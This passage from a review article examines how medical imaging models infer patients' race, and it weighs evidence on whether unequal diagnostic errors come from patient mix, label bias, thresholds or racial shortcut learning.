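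Lee and colleagues think differences in body fat are a likely cause. They report that accuracy also fell to 0.554 when they matched the two groups by body-mass index as well as age, which would mean that build explains almost all of the model's ability to identify race. This is hard to believe. The groups' average indexes were 28.6 and 26.9, and the index varied so much within each group that guessing race from it alone would be right only about 57 percent of the time. Matching on such a weak predictor shouldn't lower the model's accuracy that far from 96 percent. The 0.554 figure is also identical to three decimal places to the result for cropped images. Someone should repeat this test before anyone relies on it.

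In the chest X-rays that Gichoya and colleagues studied, comparing patients of similar build had no such effect.

### Diseases and who gets an image

Disease rates differ between racial groups, partly because living conditions and access to care differ. In the Cedars-Sinai heart ultrasound data, Duffy and colleagues report chronic kidney disease in 41 percent of Black patients' records and 25 percent of White patients' records. For heart failure, the figures are 53 and 44 percent. Many of these diseases change how the heart looks, so a model that detects them can guess race better than chance without any other information.

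On tissue slides, diagnosis explains much less of models' ability to predict race. Chen and colleagues grouped their cases by the wording of the diagnosis and measured how well models predicted race within each group. Across 25 organs, the AUROC was only 0.012 lower on average within these groups. The groups were broad, though, and two patients with the same diagnosis can differ in how advanced the disease is.

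Chen and colleagues, whose models predicted race best from skin slides, suggest pigment in the skin's outer layer as one possible source of the signal. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that this layer was important to a race classifier. Chen and colleagues also mention that doctors biopsy psoriasis at different rates in different racial groups. If a biopsy is harder to get for some patients, their slides may show a different mix of cases, and a model could learn to predict race from that mix.

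Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, tried to describe the cues in words. They built a system that describes how two sets of X-rays differ. Language models propose differences after processing 20 images from each set, and another model scores each proposal against the full sets. The team trained a race classifier on 15,000 chest X-rays, then compared the images the classifier labeled White with those it labeled Asian, using only predictions with more than 95 percent confidence.

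The system associated the "White" images with large hernias, the position of breathing tubes, and catheters ending at a particular point near the heart. For the "Asian" images, seven of the top ten differences involved normal findings. Shen and colleagues conclude that race prediction depends largely on "non-biological confounders", such as differences in hospital practice.

The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. Hernias and catheters are signs of illness or treatment, so the descriptions fit a difference in health at least as well as one in imaging technique. The team matched patients by age and sex when comparing pneumonia survivors with patients who had died, but describes no such matching for this comparison. The system also uses models trained on medical images and text. Radiologists' reports describe tubes and diseases far more often than the normal shape of a collarbone,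 so the system could easily miss an anatomical difference that radiologists never write about.

### The limits of heat maps and generated images

Many of the heat maps used to find the signal for race in chest X-rays are unreliable. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* compares eight ways of making them for a chest X-ray race classifier. If a map is good, the classifier should be able to predict race from the highlighted area alone and should fail when that area is missing. With 30 percent of the image highlighted, only one of the eight methods passed both tests. If the information is spread across the whole image, there may be no small region to find.

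In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) combine heat maps from many images to distinguish concentrated signals from diffuse ones. Their experiments here concern sex, not race. In an earlier paper, which introduced this way of ranking regions, they reported that models diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain MRI use cues to both sex and race.

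Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, trained a model to redraw a chest X-ray as if the patient's recorded race were different. In principle, comparing the two versions could show what the model associates with race. Ma and colleagues instead used the pairs to test diagnostic models, and write that the exact mechanisms of race prediction remain unclear. Their method assumes that race can vary while the anatomy and disease in the image stay the same. If anatomy is part of what reveals race, redrawn images that keep it the same can't show the whole signal.

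### How much is still unexplained

The signal that reveals race differs by type of image. In heart ultrasound, the signal was weak, and age, sex and illness could account for most of it. In brain MRI, most of the signal appears to be anatomical, though the experiments don't identify which structures matter. In heart MRI, most of the signal comes from outside the heart, and body fat is the leading candidate.

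Chest X-rays have the strongest signal and the least complete explanation. Views and settings contribute, but Lotter's experiments don't give them a share of the total. The gray-level result allows a rough estimate of what remains. If a model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in two groups, an AUROC corresponds to a distance d between the centers of the curves, measured in standard deviations:

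AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

When independent clues combine, their squared distances (d²) add up. The gray levels' AUROC of 0.77 corresponds to a d² of about 1.1, and the whole image's 0.98 to about 8.4. A model would need nearly eight independent clues as informative as the gray levels to match the whole image. Age, sex, disease and build together have an AUROC of 0.65, which corresponds to a d² of only 0.3.

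This calculation is crude, because the scores come from different patients and real clues overlap. But the factors researchers have measured predict race much less accurately than models do from whole X-rays. Even if a developer standardized the brightness and view of every chest X-ray, a model could probably still infer race.

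## How unequal errors arise in models that never receive race

A diagnostic model can miss disease more often in one racial group than in another even though race is not among its inputs. The best-known evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models separately on the Boston collection, the Stanford collection and 112,120 X-rays from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and then on all three combined (707,626 images). The models received only the images, and the team used the patients' race, sex, age and insurance afterwards to compare errors across groups.

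### Sick patients whom the model calls healthy

The study concerns one label, "no finding", which applies to an X-ray if the labeling program marked no disease as present. A disease that the program marked as uncertain counts as absent. Because the model is predicting health here, a false positive is a sick patient whom it calls healthy, so the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate:

P(model predicts "no finding" | patient's group, at least one disease present)

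Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues chose to study this error because of its effect on triage, in which software sorts patients by urgency. A sick patient labeled with the wrong disease still sees a doctor, who can correct the mistake, but one labeled healthy goes to the back of the queue.

Only the Boston data included race and insurance. With a shared threshold, underdiagnosis was more common among Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) later compared the gaps in the Boston results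 with those expected by chance. The highest and lowest rates among four groups defined by race and sex were 12.2 percentage points apart. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 1.7 points, or 3.6 after allowing for repeated images of the same patients.

The NIH results differed, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. The NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and the estimate for patients over 80 is based on 37 images.

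The groups with the most underdiagnosis also had the fewest false positives (healthy patients whom the model called sick). Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence against noise, because a model that was merely less reliable for a group would make more errors of both kinds. They concluded that the models selectively underdiagnose underserved patients and may amplify existing bias in doctors' reports. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* describes the same pattern in newer models that learn from images and text together.

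A different measure would reverse part of the result. Among patients the model labeled healthy, the share who were actually ill tended to be lower for women than for men, and lower for young patients than for old ones, because illness was less common among women and young patients. A "healthy" label was therefore more likely to be correct for some of the groups whose ill members the model missed most often.

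### The dispute over the cause

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the experiment can't show where these gaps come from, because the racial groups differ in age and in which diseases they have, and the labels may be less accurate for some groups. Any of these could produce unequal errors. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, likewise want researchers to account for such differences before attributing a gap to race.

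Age is the simplest case. In the Stanford data, 9 percent of images of Black women over 40 were labeled "no finding," compared with 21 percent for Black women under 40. For White women, the figures were 7 and 15 percent. A model trained on these data can learn that young-looking chests are healthy more often than older ones, and may then miss disease more often in young patients of any race. Black patients in both collections are younger on average than White patients, so a model that makes this error will tend to miss disease more often in Black patients.

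The mix of diseases matters because the "no finding" label separates healthy patients from those with any disease, whether obvious or subtle. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the sick patients their models missed were less likely than other sick patients to have pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and more likely to have a lung lesion. Among Boston X-rays with at least one finding, about 38 percent of White patients' images show effusion, compared with 27 percent of Black patients', based on patient counts in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). A model that recognizes effusion more easily than other diseases would therefore miss a larger share of the sick Black patients than of the sick White patients.

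The argument about labels is more troubling because it concerns whether the test can detect bias at all. Suppose 100 Black patients are ill and radiologists overlooked the disease in 20 of them. A model that has learned the radiologists' habits misses the same 20, and the test counts those answers as correct because the radiologists also reported those patients as healthy. If a model detects the disease in all 100, the test counts 20 of its answers as errors. Such labels can make a biased model appear fair, or the reverse. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split their data at random into training and test sets, so any bias in the training labels is also in the test labels.

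Bernhardt and colleagues add that the labels are noisy in any case. Compared with radiologists' own annotations, the Stanford program's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76. (F1 combines the share of true cases that the program finds with the share of its positive labels that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

#### Resampling the test patients

Glocker and colleagues, from the same London group, tested how much of the gap comes from the mix of patients. They trained the same kind of network on the Boston and Stanford data and chose one threshold for each model that gave an overall false positive rate of 20 percent. Without changing the models, they then built new test sets by resampling the old ones so that the racial groups were equal in size and had similar ages and rates of disease.

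| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underdiagnosis rate ("no finding")** | | | |
| Boston, original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Boston, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Stanford, original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| Stanford, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| **Sensitivity for pleural effusion** | | | |
| Boston, original test set | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Boston, resampled | 85% | 82% | 80% |
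| Stanford, original test set | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| Stanford, resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |

Resampling removed the underdiagnosis gap at Stanford and most of it in Boston. It had almost no effect on the gap for effusion, which the models still missed more often in Black patients at both hospitals. Age and disease frequency therefore explain most of the underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported, but not the gap for effusion.

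Glocker and colleagues also tested each model at the other hospital, and the gaps barely changed. For Black patients in Boston, for example, the underdiagnosis rate was 25 percent whether the model was trained on data from Boston or Stanford. If the bias came from local training data, training the model elsewhere should have changed the gaps. The researchers infer that the composition of the test set is the likelier cause. This is reasonable, but the experiment would not reveal a bias that the two hospitals share, and the same kind of program produced both sets of labels from American radiologists' reports.

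Explaining the gap by age also doesn't help the patients whose disease the model misses. The resampled test set doesn't match the hospital's real patients, among whom the model called 25 percent of sick Black patients healthy, compared with 19 percent of sick White patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues similarly argue that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even where disease is less common in one group.

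The choice of remedy still depends on the cause. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct for differences in the mix of patients by reweighting the training data or adjusting thresholds. They think relabeling the images is the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, when labels are systematically wrong in one group.

### Why equal ranking can go with unequal errors

The Boston effusion model detected a smaller share of sick Black patients than of sick White or Asian patients, even though it ranked sick patients above healthy ones at least as well among Black patients. Its AUROC was 0.91 for Black patients, 0.90 for Asian patients and 0.89 for White patients.

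A model that never receives race can make unequal errors when one group's scores are lower overall. Suppose a model gives each patient a score. Within each group, the scores of healthy and diseased patients follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. In Group A, healthy patients average 0 and diseased patients average 2. In Group B, every score is 0.5 lower, so healthy patients average −0.5 and diseased patients average 1.5. The hospital counts any score above 1.16 as positive.

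| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 63% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 5% |

The healthy and diseased averages are 2 apart in each group, so the formula in the previous section gives an AUROC of Φ(2/√2) = 0.92 for both. Sensitivity depends on how far the threshold falls below the diseased average, which is 0.84 in Group A and 0.34 in Group B. The model therefore misses 20 of every 100 sick patients in Group A and 37 in Group B.

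The model already separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups, so a better encoder isn't the obvious remedy. With a threshold of 0.66, Group B would have exactly the same error rates as Group A, though whether hospitals should use different thresholds for different races is a separate policy question.

The example also produces the inverse pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues observed, with more missed disease and fewer false alarms in the same group. They were right that noise wouldn't produce this pattern. But the pattern shows only that one group's scores are shifted relative to the other's, not why, and biased labels are only one possible cause.

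#### Even an ideal model has unequal errors

Even the best possible model usually has different error rates for groups whose health differs. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a model that outputs the true probability of disease given everything in its input.

For example, suppose X-rays show either a dense shadow, which means disease in 80 percent of cases, or a faint one, which means disease in 20 percent. These rates are the same for everyone. The ideal model outputs 80 percent for a dense shadow and 20 percent for a faint one, and the hospital calls anything above 50 percent positive.

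In Group A, 500 patients have dense shadows, of whom 400 are sick, and 500 have faint ones, of whom 100 are sick. The model catches the 400 with dense shadows, or 80 percent of the group's sick patients. In Group B, 200 patients have dense shadows and 800 have faint ones, with 160 sick patients in each set. The model again catches only those with dense shadows, which is 50 percent of the sick patients. The false positive rate is 20 percent in Group A and 6 percent in Group B. The predictions are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and knowing a patient's race would not improve them, because a given shadow indicates the same chance of disease in either group. The errors differ because a larger share of the sick patients in Group B have faint shadows.

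Pfohl and colleagues show that if sick patients look alike in both groups, and healthy patients do too, any model without race as an input has equal error rates at every threshold, even if the disease is more common in one group. Unequal errors beyond chance therefore mean that the images of patients labeled sick, or of those labeled healthy, differ between the groups. The patients may differ in age, severity or type of disease, the hospital may image them differently, or the labels may be wrong more often in one group.

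### The same pattern in 117 models

Glocker and colleagues studied two labels and mainly one kind of network. Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds more generally. They took nine public encoders, some trained on medical images and others on everyday pictures, and left their weights unchanged. For each encoder, they fitted a separate prediction layer for each of 13 findings, including pneumonia, fractures and effusion, for a total of 117 models. None of the models received race as an input. Each had a single threshold, chosen to catch 80 percent of the positive cases in a validation set.

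For each model, the team measured the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest values. They compared White, Black and Asian patients at both hospitals, and Hispanic patients in Boston. This gap can't be negative, and small groups produce one by chance. To estimate how large a gap chance would produce, the team redrew the test patients at random 1,000 times, keeping each patient's images together.

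When the team shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap could only be due to chance, a simpler test that treats every image as a separate patient still found a "significant" gap in false positive rates 52 percent of the time. The test that redraws whole patients did so 5 percent of the time, as it should.

| Race gap within one hospital | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
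| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant gap in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Gap in false positive rate expected by chance | 0.038 | 0.029 |

These models predict diseases, so a false positive here is a false alarm. For every 100 X-rays that didn't show the disease, the typical model in Boston raised 12 more false alarms in one racial group than in another. At Stanford, the difference was 6.

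The evidence that the models also miss disease unequally is weaker. No race gap in sensitivity was significant at either hospital. But in Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, about twice the 29 expected by chance. A shift in scores would produce this pattern. Among patients under 40, the typical model raised false alarms on 13 percent of Hispanic patients' X-rays and 28 percent of White patients' X-rays, and it detected 50 percent of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70 percent in White patients. At Stanford, the group with the fewest false alarms had the lowest sensitivity in 48 models, slightly more than the 39 expected by chance. Black patients had the lowest sensitivity there in 69 models.

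Combining the two hospitals' test data gives a different and misleading result. On the combined test set, 40 of the 117 models had a significant race gap in AUROC. But all of the Hispanic test patients came from Boston and most of the Asian ones from Stanford, so part of the apparent gap between races comes from differences between the hospitals.

Lotfinia and colleagues also compared patients of similar age at the same hospital whose X-rays showed the same view. The gap in false positive rates remained significant in 88 of the 117 models. Glocker and colleagues had found that balancing age and disease removed most of the gap for "no finding", a label that Lotfinia and colleagues did not test. Both studies found that a gap remains for specific diseases. False positive rates also differed significantly between patients with Medicare, Medicaid and private insurance in almost every model, but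 most of these gaps were no longer significant within age bands, because Medicare patients are much older than the others.

#### Deleting race from the training reports

To test directly whether removing race from training data removes the gap, the researchers trained 22 more encoders on the Boston X-rays. Some learned by matching each image to its radiology report, so words about race in a report could influence which features the encoder computes.

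The team made two edited versions of the reports. In one, software deleted 14 words for race and sex, along with every age written in digits. In the other, it added a sentence to each report naming the patient's race, sex and age band. The team then fitted diagnostic models on the resulting encoders, as before, and measured the average race gap in false positive rates within the two hospitals.

| How the team trained the encoder | Models with a significant gap | Median gap |
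|---|---|---|
| Reports without race, sex or age | 25 of 26 | 0.092 |
| Reports that name race, sex and age | 26 of 26 | 0.102 |
| Equal numbers of images from each racial category | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| All available images, in their natural proportions | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| No training (random weights) | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

Deleting race from the reports made almost no difference to the gap. It was slightly smaller than when every report named race, but none of the 52 direct comparisons between an edited version and the original reports showed a significant change. Balancing the training data by race didn't help consistently either. In 78 direct comparisons between balanced and natural proportions, on patients from both hospitals combined, the gap grew significantly in 7 and shrank significantly in 8.

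The experiment is a convincing test of removing race from text because the two versions of the reports differ so much. The software deleted the words for race from one version, while every report in the other names the patient's race. But the software deleted sex and age along with race, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The X-rays stayed the same, so the encoders could still have picked up signs of race from the pixels.

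The encoder with random weights provides the strongest evidence about the cause. It was never trained, so it could not have learned to recognize race, yet its gap was as large as that of the public encoders. Unequal errors can therefore arise without a learned racial shortcut in the encoder. The final prediction layer, which the team did train, could still have learned a shortcut, because even random features retain some information about race. Other experiments are needed to test whether diagnostic models use that information. But the simplest explanation for such similar gaps across such different encoders is something they all share, namely the patients, the labels and a single threshold for everyone.

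On patients from both hospitals combined, encoders trained on reports often had smaller gaps than those trained on images alone or on disease labels. The gap differed significantly in 54 comparisons, and the report-trained encoder had the smaller gap in 51 of them. Training on reports narrowed the gap more reliably than deleting race from the reports did. Report-trained encoders also ranked patients better overall, with an AUROC about 0.04 to 0.05 higher.

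#### What the AUROC results leave open

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that developers should examine the threshold for each group before they retrain a model. This advice depends on the model ranking cases about equally well in every group. Their tests don't prove that it does, because a non-significant gap may still be real but too small for the test to detect.

For the typical Boston model, the AUROC gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be statistically significant, even before a correction for testing many models. A real difference of 0.05, such as 0.85 in one group and 0.80 in another, could easily go undetected. The researchers checked this by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest racial group. The test detected a gap only 25 percent of the time when the noise created a typical AUROC gap of 0.042, and 64 percent of the time when the typical gap was 0.078.

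Sample size also partly explains the contrast between the two measures. Most X-rays don't show any given disease, so a false positive rate can be estimated from many images. AUROC and sensitivity depend on the much smaller number that do show it. A statistical test can therefore detect a gap in false positive rates and miss an equally important gap in AUROC. For the same reason, finding no significant gap in sensitivity is only weak evidence that sensitivity is equal.

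Glocker and colleagues give more precise figures because "no finding" and effusion are common labels. Within each hospital, the AUROCs of the three racial groups differed by only 0.01 or 0.02 on the original test sets. This is better evidence that the models rank patients about equally well in each group, at least for those two labels. But on the resampled Stanford test set, the AUROC for effusion was 0.85 for Black patients, 0.87 for White patients and 0.88 for Asian patients, and Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. Resampling reuses the same images, so the result is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. Still, it is a reason not to assume that new thresholds would correct all of the unequal errors.

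Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that future studies choose in advance how large an AUROC gap would matter and test whether the real gap is smaller. This would require many more patients from minority groups.

### When the label itself is biased

All of these measurements assume that the recorded labels are about right. Label bias is systematic error in these labels that differs between groups, so that P(L | Y), the probability of label L given a patient's true condition Y, depends on the group. For instance, doctors might record a disease in 90 percent of the sick patients in one group and 70 percent in another. Training pushes a model toward predicting L, because the penalty compares each prediction only with L. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, classified 19 percent of the instances of bias it found in the literature as label or annotation bias. This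 figure reflects how often researchers report such bias, which may be very different from how much harm it does.

The clearest example comes from insurance data. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programs. The software did not take race as an input. It was meant to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

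Cost tends to rise with illness, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the difference at about $1,800 a year for patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A model that accurately predicts cost as a substitute for medical need will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. At the score where the software automatically selected patients for the program, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Eliminating this disparity would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

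Removing race could not have prevented this bias, because the model never received race. Checking the predictions against the label, cost, would not have revealed it either, since Black and White patients with the same score had similar costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' illnesses. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients at the same score fell by 84 percent.

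The label on a medical image is often a doctor's judgment, and the standard doctors apply may be flawed. Black patients with arthritis of the knee report more pain than White patients whose X-rays look equally severe to radiologists. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the radiologists' grading scale instead misses something that the X-ray shows. Researchers had developed that scale decades earlier in White British populations.

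A model trained to reproduce the radiologists' grades would have inherited any such blind spot. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a network to predict how much pain each patient reported. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial disparity in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. Much of the unexplained pain therefore corresponded to something visible in the knee. This matters for treatment because doctors consider arthritis severity when deciding who should get a knee replacement. The improvement also depended on training the network on a racially and socioeconomically diverse group of patients.

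Reported pain is an imperfect label because it is subjective, and more than half of the disparity remained unexplained. But patients' reports of pain contained information that the radiologists' grades lacked. For chest X-rays, researchers could similarly replace labels extracted from radiologists' reports with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed by other means. They could then measure how much of the gap in underdiagnosis comes from the models and how much from the radiologists' reports.

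## Whether diagnostic models use the race they can infer

A diagnostic model could make unequal errors by inferring a patient's race and using it in the diagnosis. For this to happen, the image must contain information about race, as chest X-rays, mammograms and brain scans do. The model's encoder must keep that information in its features, even though it wasn't trained to predict race. The prediction layer must then weight those features so that the diagnosis varies with race. This would be shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease.

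There is good evidence that diagnostic models encode race, but researchers disagree about how much they use it.

### Why encoding doesn't prove use

The prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a feature can be present without affecting the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues describe three ways predicting a disease and predicting race can be related. Suppose an encoder can compute two features, x₁ and x₂, which vary independently and equally around zero.

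| | Diseased if | In Group A if | Do the diagnostic features predict race? | Does the diagnosis vary with race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | x₁ > 0 | x₂ > 0 | No | No |
| Shared features, unrelated answers | x₁ + x₂ > 0 | x₁ − x₂ > 0 | Yes | No |
| Shared features, related answers | x₁ + x₂ > 0 | x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0 | Yes | Yes |

If predicting the disease and predicting race use separate features, training for the disease doesn't require the encoder to compute x₂, the feature needed to predict race, so nobody can predict race from the encoder's output. If the two tasks share features but their answers are unrelated, a new prediction layer could recover race perfectly from that output, although race has no bearing on the diagnosis. The diagnosis differs systematically between racial groups only if the answers are related.

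### Predicting race from a diagnostic model's features

To test whether a disease-detection model encodes race, researchers usually freeze its encoder's weights and replace its prediction layer with a new one trained to predict race. When Gichoya's team did this, the new layer could predict race even where race and disease were poorly correlated. They concluded that diagnostic models are at risk of relying on race.

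Glocker and colleagues showed the weakness of this test by applying it to encoders that could not have learned a racial shortcut. One had trained only on White patients, so it had no chance to learn that race goes with disease. Another had trained only on everyday photographs, and a third had random weights. On the Stanford X-rays, the new layers had these AUROCs:

| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
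|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| No training (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Training a model to detect disease added almost no information about race to what features for recognizing everyday objects already contained. Glocker and colleagues compare checking whether race can be predicted from a model's features to a medical test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. A negative result would rule out that the model uses race, but a positive result does little to show that it does.

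Diagnostic models also encode much less information about race than race classifiers do. Networks that the team trained to predict race directly had an AUROC of roughly 0.96, about 0.17 higher on average than the 0.79 from diagnostic features. By the rough formula used earlier for combining clues, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a d² of 1.3 and 0.96 to about 6, so the diagnostic features contain around a fifth of the signal. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports a similar AUROC of 0.77 for predicting race from the features of another diagnostic model on Stanford X-rays.

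The evidence from mammograms is similar. Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, used 451,642 images from 23,057 women at Emory. They trained models to grade breast density, which affects cancer risk, on a four-level scale. A separate classifier trained to predict race distinguished Black from White women with an AUROC of 0.95. Predicting race from the frozen features of the density models gave an AUROC of 0.81 for the model trained only on Black women, 0.83 for the one trained only on White women, and 0.79 for the one trained on both. If the density models had learned to use race, the model trained on both groups should have encoded it most strongly, but it encoded race slightly less strongly than the others.

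The model trained on both groups was also about equally accurate for Black (82 percent), White (83 percent) and Asian women (82 percent), although its training data included no Asian women, whose breasts were denser on average. This is reassuring, but the model could still tend to grade too high for one group and too low for another, because accuracy counts both errors the same way.

### Teaching one model both disease and race

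Glocker and colleagues also trained a single encoder with separate prediction layers for disease, sex and race, a method known as multitask learning. If race were useful for detecting disease, making the encoder learn race should change how well the model detects disease. The AUROCs for "no finding" and effusion stayed within 0.01 of the ordinary model's at both hospitals, while the multitask model predicted race about as well as a dedicated classifier.

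One objection is that an ordinary model may already infer race and so gain nothing from learning it explicitly. Glocker and colleagues reply that the ordinary model's frozen features should then predict race nearly as well as the multitask model does, but they score 0.17 lower. This is a good argument against heavy reliance on race, but it doesn't rule out weaker reliance.

The error rates also changed in a way that the AUROCs don't show. In Boston, the gap in sensitivity for effusion between White and Black patients grew from 5 points in the ordinary model to 12 in the multitask model (86 and 74 percent). At Stanford it grew only from 6 to 8 points, which could be chance. One comparison per hospital is weak evidence, but the Boston result is what one would expect if a prediction layer uses race when the features contain it in a clear form.

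### Inspecting the features

The same team inspected the features with principal component analysis, which finds the combination of features that varies most among patients, then the one that varies most among those at right angles to it, and so on. In the ordinary model, the first combination separated sick from healthy patients, and the racial groups largely overlapped along it. In the multitask model, the first combination mainly separated patients by sex, the second by disease, and the third and fourth by race. The multitask model seems to use shared features to make unrelated predictions.

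In statistical tests, the model's scores for effusion differed between Black patients and the other two groups, and its scores for "no finding" differed between Asian patients and the others. These differences don't prove that the model uses race, because the images of sick patients may themselves differ between groups. But the model could use race even if a plot of its features shows no racial clusters, because its prediction layer can give a large weight to a combination of features that varies little across images.

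Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that diagnostic models use the race they can infer, but say they might have missed weak links. Sutariya and Petersen interpret the results as showing racial shortcut learning "only to a minor degree, if at all", because the diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as the model trained on everyday photographs.

### Changing how much race a model encodes

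The tests so far mostly examine finished models. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead changed how strongly a model encodes an attribute and measured whether its errors became more equal or less equal across groups (*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*).

Their method adds a second prediction layer for the attribute, such as race, to a diagnostic model. At each step of training, the software changes the encoder's weights in proportion to

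−(g_disease + λ · g_race),

where each g is the direction in which that layer's penalty rises fastest. When λ is zero, the encoder learns only from the disease labels. A positive λ makes it encode race more strongly. A negative λ reverses the lesson and pushes the encoder toward features from which the second layer can't predict race. The team used 25 values of λ with five random starting points each, giving 125 models. For each model, they measured encoding with a new layer on frozen features and unfairness by how much the error rates differed between patients. If unfairness rises consistently with encoding, the method indicates a shortcut.

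Brown and colleagues count an effect as a shortcut only if it changes fairness without improving accuracy much. They need this condition because some attributes are medically informative. Older people have more heart and lung disease, for example, so using age may make a model more accurate.

They first tested the method on age, using X-rays from the NIH hospital and models that detect effusion. They removed some patients from the training data to make age predict effusion better or worse. In this table, a positive correlation means that models that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

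| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Age difference increased | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Ages balanced | close to 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The method therefore found the strongest shortcut where the researchers had created one. The experiment also shows that the amount of age information a model encodes is, by itself, a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. Among models that could predict age to within about nine years on average, performance changed by 1.6 percent per decade of patients' age after training on balanced data and by 47 percent after training on the data with the larger age difference.

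Researchers trained models to detect an enlarged heart on Stanford X-rays of Black and White patients, and altered how strongly the models encoded race. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (the correlation was 0.47 and highly significant). Some of the altered models were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate. This is the most direct evidence that a diagnostic model uses race, because the researchers changed the encoding themselves and the errors changed with it.

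Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its size. Many of the 125 models encoded far more or far less information about race than an ordinary model would, so the correlation doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's gap comes from race. The race experiment also covers only one disease at one hospital. Removing information about race from an encoder may also remove information about body size or imaging view, since both correlate with race, and either could affect the errors.

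Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model that was less likely to detect acne in older patients. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model encoded age strongly, but changing how strongly it did so did not significantly affect fairness (a correlation of 0.18, p = 0.07). They treat this as unfairness without a shortcut. That conclusion is shaky because the correlation is almost as large as the 0.22 they accepted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

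### Do models that encode more race make less equal errors?

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied the question on a much larger scale, using about 854,000 chest X-rays from six public datasets (four American, one Spanish and one Vietnamese). Only the Boston and Stanford datasets record race.

The team trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, covering every combination of four labels ("no finding", effusion, collapsed lung and enlarged heart), four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starting points. To measure how strongly each model encoded an attribute, they froze the model's features and trained a new layer to predict the attribute from them. The fairness gap was the difference in underdiagnosis between two groups, such as Black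 and White patients.

Among models trained in the ordinary way, those that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race when predicting effusion, 0.59 for sex when predicting collapsed lung, and, when predicting "no finding", 0.82 for age and 0.81 for sex and race combined. Yang and colleagues conclude that medical imaging models use demographic shortcuts.

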